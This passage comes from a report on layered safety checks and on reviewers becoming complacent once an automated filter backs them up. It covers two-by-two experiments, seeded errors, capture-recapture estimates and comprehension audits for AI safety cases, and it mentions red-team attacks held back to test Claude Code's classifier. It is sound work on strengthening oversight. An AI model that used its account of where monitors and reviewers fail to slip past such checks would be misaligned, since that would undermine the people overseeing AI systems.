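| Shared causes of failure are rare enough | A list of what the layers have in common, including training data, policies and suppliers, with tests of what happens when each goes wrong |
| Safeguards have not led to riskier use | Records of how many tasks the system handles, and what access it has, before and after each new safeguard |

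Barrett and colleagues ask for much of what is in the first row. They want developers to give reviewers sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and enough detail to judge how human oversight operates and whether it would hold up under pressure. Eslamimehr wants developers to include estimates of the correlation between layers and of the share of cases with a common cause. Red-team exercises could supply both estimates, though with the same weakness as mock attacks.

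The evidence also limits how low a failure rate a developer can credibly claim. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If ten safeguards failed together once in ten billion cases, a tester would need about ten billion cases on average to see one joint failure. A developer who can't run such a test has to defend the independence assumption in some other way or claim a higher failure rate.

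In the example, a developer who has measured the filter but not both layers together should claim 5%. If tests of both layers together support 4.1% or 2%, the developer can claim that figure instead, after allowing for sampling error. To claim the original 0.5%, the developer would need evidence that employees with a filter behind them still catch nine-tenths of what the filter misses.

Even a well-supported figure can go out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating how long a safety case remains valid and which changes require a new assessment. Those changes should include any upgrade to the filter. Employees who hear that the filter has become more accurate may check less carefully, so the developer would need to remeasure their miss rate even if their own task had not changed.

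## Measuring relaxation and correlated failure

A company's own records can easily hide relaxation. In the accounts office, the company knows about the bad invoices that the clerk rejects or the filter stops. It learns of an invoice that got past both only if an auditor or a supplier notices. In the earlier example of a thousand bad invoices, the clerk passes 100, the filter stops 80 of those, and the company pays the other 20. If one in ten of those payments is discovered, the company learns of two.

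If the clerk relaxes and misses 30%, the filter stops 240 and the company pays 60, but it learns of only six of those. Chance could easily explain a rise from two to six. The obvious change in the records is that the filter now stops three times as many invoices, which looks like a success. To find out what is happening, the company needs an experiment with errors it already knows about.

### Randomising the filter and the announcement

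When a company introduces a filter, software starts catching errors and reviewers learn that it does. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes from each other or from anything else that changed at the time, such as the patients at the Polish colonoscopy centres. A two-by-two experiment separates the two effects by randomising whether a filter acts on a reviewer's work and, independently, whether the company tells the reviewer that one does.

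The table shows the share of errors that would get through in an invented example. Reviewers miss 10% of errors when they expect no filter and 25% when they expect one. The filter misses 20%, independently of the reviewers.

| | No filter acts | Filter acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer expects no filter | 10% | 2% |
| Reviewer expects a filter | 25% | 5% |

The left column isolates the effect of belief, because no filter is working in either cell. The share rises from 10% to 25% when reviewers expect a filter, and this rise measures relaxation. In the top row, reviewers stay as careful as before, and the filter lowers the share from 10% to 2%. If a company installs a filter and announces it, the share falls only to 5%, so relaxation removes three points of the possible eight-point reduction. The bottom-left cell also gives the share if the filter stopped working and nobody noticed.

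The company should compare the reviewers' own miss rates as well as the errors that get past both the reviewers and the filter, because a working filter catches most of the extra errors that reviewers miss when they relax. An unannounced filter shouldn't affect the reviewers' own miss rate, since they decide first. If it does, they have probably found out about the filter, perhaps because invoices came back to them.

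Telling people about a filter that doesn't exist is deceptive. An honest version would tell each reviewer the true chance that a filter covers their work, either 90% or 10%, and then draw lots to decide whether it does. This fills all four cells, though two of them will be small and the reviewers' beliefs will differ less. Some work will have no filter behind it, so this design suits mistakes that the company can reverse, such as duplicate payments.

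Assigning people is safer than assigning days, because habits can carry over, as they may have for the Polish endoscopists. A clerk who relaxes on Mondays because of a filter could stay relaxed on Tuesdays without one. Where colleagues talk about their work, the company may have to assign whole teams.

### Recording the person's verdict first

The experiment has to store each reviewer's verdict before the reviewer can see the filter's. Otherwise it can't separate relaxation from automation bias, which was the problem in the study of prescribing students. Reviewers who know a filter is coming may already have relaxed before they give a verdict, as the Nigerian health workers may have. To show whether that knowledge mattered, the experiment also needs a group that expects no filter.

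The filter should also run silently on the items that the reviewer rejects. Normally it receives only approved items, so there is no record of whether it would have caught the errors that the reviewer caught. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the two checks tend to fail on the same items.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

A seeded error is a known fault planted in real work to see whether a check catches it. An established example is threat image projection at airports. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. If not, staff examine the bag further.

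Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more real items. When a screener's hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

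Screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the fakes. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real errors get through. In the two-by-two experiment, every group can receive the same mix of seeded errors, so the comparison can still work if those errors are a little too easy to catch. It would fail if they were very easy, because even a relaxed reviewer would catch them.

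The fake images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their scores no longer measure how well they find weapons.

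The flaws seem to have inflated the scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested another 83 screeners on the same images and estimated that removing the flaws would lower the airport's hit rate by about one percentage point. Leaving out threats in sparsely packed bags and trays lowered it by about ten points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so putting fakes in easy places distorted the results much more than the flaws did.

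An accounts office could do the equivalent by copying frauds that once got through, rather than inventing obvious ones. For documents, the 2026 study *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* is a useful model. It used 145 planted errors in scientific manuscripts, including numbers that contradicted a table, conclusions that reversed the findings and claims stronger than the results supported. Planting several kinds of error can show which kinds get past both checks.

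The people who tune the filter shouldn't see all the seeded errors. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier, it withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had studied. A company testing its invoice checks must also remove every seeded error after both checks have decided, so that it doesn't pay any fake invoices.

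### Effort as well as results

Measuring reviewers' effort can reveal a change in care much sooner than counting their misses, because effort can be measured on every item, not just those with errors. Cymek measured search time and the area searched. An accounts office could record the time spent on each invoice and whether the clerk opened the purchase order.

Measuring effort can't replace measuring results, though. Detection fell while measured effort held steady in Cymek's robot experiment, and the reverse happened in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment. False alarms matter too, because a reviewer who flags more of everything will catch more errors without looking any harder. Buser and colleagues had no usable record of false alarms, so they couldn't distinguish a better ability to spot errors from a greater tendency to flag.

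Agarwal, Miller and colleagues warn that bot comments in software projects inflate the apparent effort of human reviewers unless researchers count those comments separately. The rise in comments among maintainers who adopted Copilot may be inflated in the same way.

Separating accounts won't catch everything, because people can paste in a language model's comments as their own. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper now overlap more in content than they used to, even when a detector doesn't flag them as AI-written. The study couldn't determine how much of the increase came from hidden AI use. If a reviewer privately consults a model similar to the one in the filter, the reviewer and the filter may miss the same errors, so the experiment should record which tools reviewers use.

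### How many seeded errors

The number of seeded errors depends on what the company wants to know.

| Question | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Does expecting a filter raise reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 20%? | About 200 per group |
| Does it raise the rate from 10% to 13%? | About 1,800 per group |
| Is the joint miss rate below 1%? | About 300, with no joint miss |
| Is the joint miss rate below 0.5%? | About 600, with no joint miss |
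| What share of the filter's misses do people catch, if it misses 5%? | About 2,000, to yield 100 filter misses |

The first two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They assume each result is independent, but one careless reviewer can produce many misses. If each reviewer sees 20 seeded errors, even a modest tendency for some people to miss more than others (an intraclass correlation of 0.05) nearly doubles the number of results needed.

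The next two rows follow from this calculation. If the true joint miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no joint miss in 300 seeded errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A company that sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no joint misses, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of seeded errors. To support the 0.5% claimed in the earlier safety case, the developer would need about 600 seeded errors with no joint miss, or about 950 with one.

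Any report on two checks should include the conditional catch rate, in the last row, because it shows what the person adds. If the checks fail independently, it equals the person's overall catch rate, and a lower rate means their failures are correlated. Measuring it takes a large sample. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands had 1,053 participants, but the testers' conditional catch rate of 5.2% is based on only 116 commands, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

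The company can save its reviewers most of this work by first running the filter alone on 2,000 seeded errors, which costs little. Reviewers then see only the 100 errors that the filter missed and a random 100 that it caught. If they catch 60 of the 100 misses, the joint miss rate is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' catch rate on those misses would still be roughly 50% to 70%.

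The saving matters because planting errors too often changes how people work. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test full of errors makes them look better than they are in ordinary work. If only 2% of items contain a seeded error, 2,000 errors require 100,000 items, while 200 require 10,000.

Overall catch rates can't show whether two checks miss the same things, because two systems with the same rate may find the same errors or entirely different ones (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). That paper compared ten AI reviewers on errors planted in astrophysics papers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a mixed pair of AI reviewers found 85 of 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews of the same kind. If the reviewers in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would be expected to find at least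 96.

Checks can also be independent in one test and correlated in another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on 1.77 million pages written by people. Two detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But two detectors from one developer often missed the same AI-written pages, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.56 across three sets of text. A company that tests its checks only for shared false alarms could wrongly conclude that their misses are independent too.

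### Estimating unseen errors from the overlap

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors both checks missed, even when the right answers are unknown. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the first sample was probably about a tenth of the population.

With two checks, the errors that the person finds are the marked animals. If the person finds n₁ errors, the filter finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total is

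N = n₁·n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) derive in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* by assuming that the two checks are independent. Under that assumption, the filter should catch the same share of the errors the person found as it catches of all errors.

Anthropic's study can be used to test the formula, because every command was dangerous and the true total is known. Testers blocked 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. Together the two checks found 943, so by this estimate 35 got past both. There were actually 1,053 commands, and 110 got past both.

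The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the estimated number of unseen misses is less than a third of the true figure. The formula assumes that the classifier catches 96% of all commands because it caught 96% of those that testers caught, but its real catch rate was 89%. The rates differ because commands that testers noticed were also easier for the classifier to catch. This correlation was only about 0.09, but it was enough to cause the undercount.

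El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations favoured a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and allows for one inspector being better than the other. It also gives 978 with Anthropic's counts. It doesn't allow for some errors being harder than others for both inspectors, which is probably the problem here. Relaxation alone wouldn't bias the estimate if the person missed easy and hard errors equally often. It would only make the overlap smaller and the estimate less precise.

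*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several such methods on documents that NASA software professionals had inspected and whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates tended to be too low and no method was accurate enough. A person and a filter would count as only two inspectors.

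Seeded faults can replace one of the checks in the formula, an approach that Briand and colleagues credit to Mills. If testers find 80 of 100 seeded faults and 40 real ones, the estimate is 50 real faults, with 10 still hidden. Critics objected that seeded faults are easier to find than real ones. If testers catch only 60% of the real faults, there are about 67, and 27 remain hidden.

An estimate that is too low can still be useful for some decisions. El Emam and Laitenberger describe a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors find 20. An estimate of 24 would make the inspection look 83% effective instead of 67%, but a company that requires 57% would correctly accept the inspection with either figure. In a safety case, the same error would make the system look safer than it is. When the two checks tend to miss the same things, a developer should treat the estimate as a minimum number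 of unseen errors.

### Changes that take months

Automation complacency grows with experience, so an experiment lasting an hour or a week could miss most of it. A company should measure reviewers before it introduces the filter, soon afterwards, and again after several months. It should also keep a comparison group of reviewers who expect no filter, for as long as that expectation remains believable.

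In a long study, reviewers get to know the seeded errors, which could raise their scores and hide a decline in care. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates on fake threats rose over the four years, even though staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images. Adding new seeded errors at each stage would help, because reviewers won't have learned to recognise them.

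The company should also follow the same people throughout. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that people now review a larger share of AI-written code changes. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if more changes now get a review but each reviewer has become less thorough, and a project-wide average would hide that.

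## Keeping the human check strong

Measurements can show that clerks have become less careful without showing why, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Some clerks leave errors to the filter because they feel that catching them is now its responsibility. Others overrate the filter, have too little attention to spare, or check out of habit without thinking. In nearly all the experiments on remedies, people saw the machine's output before or while they decided, so the results are indirect evidence about clerks who decide before the filter runs.

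### When reviewers feel less responsible

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a map and gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response but failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the six (a correlation of 0.44), though anyone who relied on it heavily might have said the same afterwards.

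An employer might respond by adding a colleague. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave a similar task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, this time all with the aid. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and pairs did no better than individuals. If both partners had been as watchful as someone working alone, and had missed events independently, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

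Personal accountability ties each verdict to one person. In the accounts office, the company could record the clerk's verdict before the filter runs, then return every invoice the filter stops to the clerk who approved it. In the earlier model of a reviewer who chooses how hard to look, adding a filter left the joint miss rate at 10% unless the reviewer was penalized for personal misses, in which case the rate fell to 3.3%.

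Experiments with students support this. In another paper from 2000, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers held them accountable.

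Accountability worked less well on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but an employer can impose accountability much more easily than it can make people feel it. The researchers also noticed this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

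Paying for accuracy may not help either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. Half could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best at a difficult task.

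Accountability can also distort the work. A clerk who hears only about invoices that the filter stopped will learn to catch the errors the filter can detect, but the company most needs the clerk to catch the errors it misses. So the company should also tell clerks about errors that auditors find later. Clerks who fear blame may reject sound invoices, so someone has to count false alarms too. It is also unfair to blame people for what they had no time or means to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has to answer for a system they can't understand or control.

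### When reviewers overrate the filter

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes does little. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail, and they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed many of the events it failed to announce. In the experiment with pairs, neither an order to verify the aid's instructions nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced errors. Training that explained the typical errors reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, from 3.84 times out of six to 2.59. But it had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed, which is the closer parallel to a clerk who trusts a filter to catch things.

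Showing people the machine's mistakes may not help unless someone points them out. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how well participants checked the next seven. Participants received no feedback, so many may not have realised that the early figures were wrong. People who were sceptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors, but an employer can't easily make staff more sceptical.

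A specific warning gives clerks more to act on than "the filter is not perfect." For example, "the filter compares invoice numbers and bank accounts, but can't detect whether the goods arrived" shows them where to look. None of these experiments tested that kind of warning. The company would have to update it whenever the filter changed, and a dishonest supplier who saw it would learn what to exploit. Clerks might also stop checking whatever the filter covers.

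The company could make that last effect deliberate by giving the clerk and the filter different tasks. Suppose half of all bad invoices are duplicates and half are for goods that never arrived. The filter misses 5% of the duplicates and can't detect missing goods. A relaxed clerk who checks for both misses 30% of each, so about 16% of bad invoices get through. Now suppose the clerk checks only for missing goods and, knowing that nobody else will, misses 10% of them. The share of bad invoices that get through falls to 7.5%, even though more duplicates do.

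The drawback is that each kind of error now has only one check, so if the filter breaks down, every duplicate gets through. People also need to know enough to do the checks left to them. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of errors such as miscopied digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

### Hiding the filter

If clerks don't know about a filter, they can't relax because of it. In the two-by-two example, an unannounced filter let through 2% of errors and an announced one let through 5%. But the secret would be hard to keep. Clerks would notice that some approved invoices never reached payment, and colleagues in other departments would know why. Once clerks found out, they might wonder what else the company was hiding.

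Secrecy also rules out other remedies. A company can't return filtered invoices to the clerk or explain what the filter doesn't check without revealing that it exists. There is also an ethical objection, because staff might choose to work less hard if they knew the real consequences of a mistake. The law may limit secrecy too where reviewers are responsible for overseeing the AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limits.

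A more honest option is to announce the filter but hide which invoices it covers. Under the earlier model, this gives the clerk more work than full coverage does, without reducing errors. If a filter that misses 20% of errors covers a random half of invoices, on average 60% of the errors that reach this stage get through. The clerk responds by missing about 17%, so the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as with full coverage or no filter. Hiding the filter's verdict until the clerk has decided is easier to defend, and the accounts office already does it. But the inspection experiments suggested that this mainly keeps the second checker careful.

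### When attention runs low

Planted errors give a tired reviewer something to find, and immediate feedback shows them what they missed, as with the fake weapons in airport X-rays. The programmers who became more careful after seeing an automated check fail seemed to lose that extra care within a task or two, so occasional planted errors may not be enough. If the company planted errors in 2% of invoices, a clerk who handles 200 a day would see four of them. Some should be errors that the filter is known to miss, because otherwise the exercise trains clerks to duplicate the filter's work.

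Forced review doesn't require planted errors. After the clerk approves a batch, software picks a few invoices at random and asks the clerk to reopen the purchase order for each and record what matches. Because the software picks the invoices after approval, the clerk can't plan to check only those carefully. Clerks may start filling in the records by habit, so a supervisor has to read some of them.

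Reducing the number of decisions leaves more time for each. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The paper proposes a system for submarines, where the technician watching for cyberattacks also has other duties. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. At busy times, it would handle more of the low-value alerts and show the technician only the riskier ones.

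Conklin and colleagues recognise that handling more alerts automatically could train the technician to approve the rest without thinking. Their design therefore records every hidden alert for later audit and regularly makes the technician review a sample. Nobody has tested this design, and they present even the link between a busy submarine and poor checking as a hypothesis. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, which fits the idea that people engage more with weightier decisions. However, Yan's experiment found no benefit from showing people fewer prompts.

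A simpler measure is to make objecting easy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than those who only had to mark the error, and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. After adjustment for other differences, accuracy was about the same. In a safety check, however, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. A clerk could then reject an invoice with one click, and someone else could call the supplier. This would require extra staff and probably produce more false alarms. The experiment can't show whether people checked less than they would have without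 AI, because everyone in it saw AI figures.

### When checking becomes shallow

Reviewers can spend time on a check without thinking much about it. One remedy is to make them commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed about 200 online workers photos of meals and asked them which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

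Some participants saw its advice and reasons immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people pause recovered just under half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong, without reducing their overall accuracy. The three ways of making them pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting.

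Users may resist these designs, which they rated as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave the designs with a pause 3.62 out of 5 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that chance could explain. Communications of the ACM cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. A company that lets staff choose the interface may therefore end up with the one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

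Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is a remedy for automation bias, but they can then take less care because they expect the AI to correct them.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial that used this order at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The researchers randomly chose about half of nearly 45,000 reviews of submitted papers to receive AI feedback. It arrived about an hour after the reviewer posted a first draft, and pointed out vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback. They revised 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews, judges preferred the new version 89% of the time, but the researchers had picked reviews where the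 reviewer had adopted most of the feedback. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

The trial did not measure how much effort reviewers put into their first drafts. Simply comparing the two groups' drafts could not have shown whether reviewers took less care, because nobody had yet received feedback on the draft they were writing. Thakkar and colleagues could run a better test on reviewers with several papers, comparing the later first drafts of those who had already received feedback with the drafts of those who had not. This would work if feedback on one review made reviewers expect it on the next. The trial also can't show whether reviewers overlooked fewer flaws in the papers, because the feedback concerned how they expressed their criticism and the system was designed not to suggest new points.

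In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which directly test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor at an AI company picks a piece of research or software and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, where they explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and what the results mean. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one of them must understand each important part. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they show they understand it, and repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

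A company needs few audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Auditors need expert knowledge and long-term access to the company, but they may hesitate to fail anyone if they depend on the company for income. The audits come at short notice because staff might otherwise cram for them.

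No company has tried the audits, and one expected benefit is uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to make more effort to understand their work because an audit might follow, citing research by Mosier in which people who saw themselves as accountable checked more. But when the researchers imposed accountability, the pilots' performance did not improve. The audit is also a later check, but it is less likely than a filter to make staff relax, because it won't correct their work and they can't pass it by hoping that someone else finds the bugs.

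### Dropping the human check

If these remedies fail or cost too much, a company can remove the human check and claim only the protection that the filter provides alone. In the earlier safety case, 5% of harmful actions got past the filter, and 4.1% got past both the filter and a relaxed employee. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful and the employee spends a minute on each action. Over 100,000 actions, the employee works for about 1,670 hours and stops nine harmful actions that the filter missed. That is about 185 hours for each one, which is worth spending to save a hospital's records but not to save a draft.

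People who can overrule a machine may make the results worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides created more than twice as many errors as they fixed. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. This is a strong argument against giving people the final decision on a task the machine does better. It doesn't apply in the same way to a clerk who decides first and can't release what the filter stops, because that clerk can reject sound invoices but can't let through a bad one that the filter would have caught.

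Another advantage of removing a weak check is that nobody can rely on it any more. The filter's engineers know that no check comes before it, and the safety case can't include a layer that hardly works.

There are good reasons to hesitate, though. The nine actions may include kinds of harm that the filter never catches, and an average can't show that. The employee's rejections also give engineers new examples to test the filter on. When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot went down, volunteers could take over because they were still there and knew how to do the work, but a company that has disbanded its reviewers can't count on having such people if its filter fails.

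Bodkin and colleagues object on principle to letting AI review replace human understanding before someone has shown that the review is adequate. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But they also consider approval without understanding meaningless, so their argument supports strengthening a weak check and gives little reason to keep one in which people approve what they haven't read.

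A company can also keep its reviewers but cite only the filter's 5% miss rate in its safety case, so that anything people catch is extra protection. The reviewers could use the same 1,670 hours to examine 5,000 randomly chosen actions for 20 minutes each. That sample would contain about 50 harmful actions, of which the filter would miss two or three. This gives less immediate protection than glancing at everything, which catches nine, but careful reviewers could work out why those two or three got past the filter, and engineers could then fix it.
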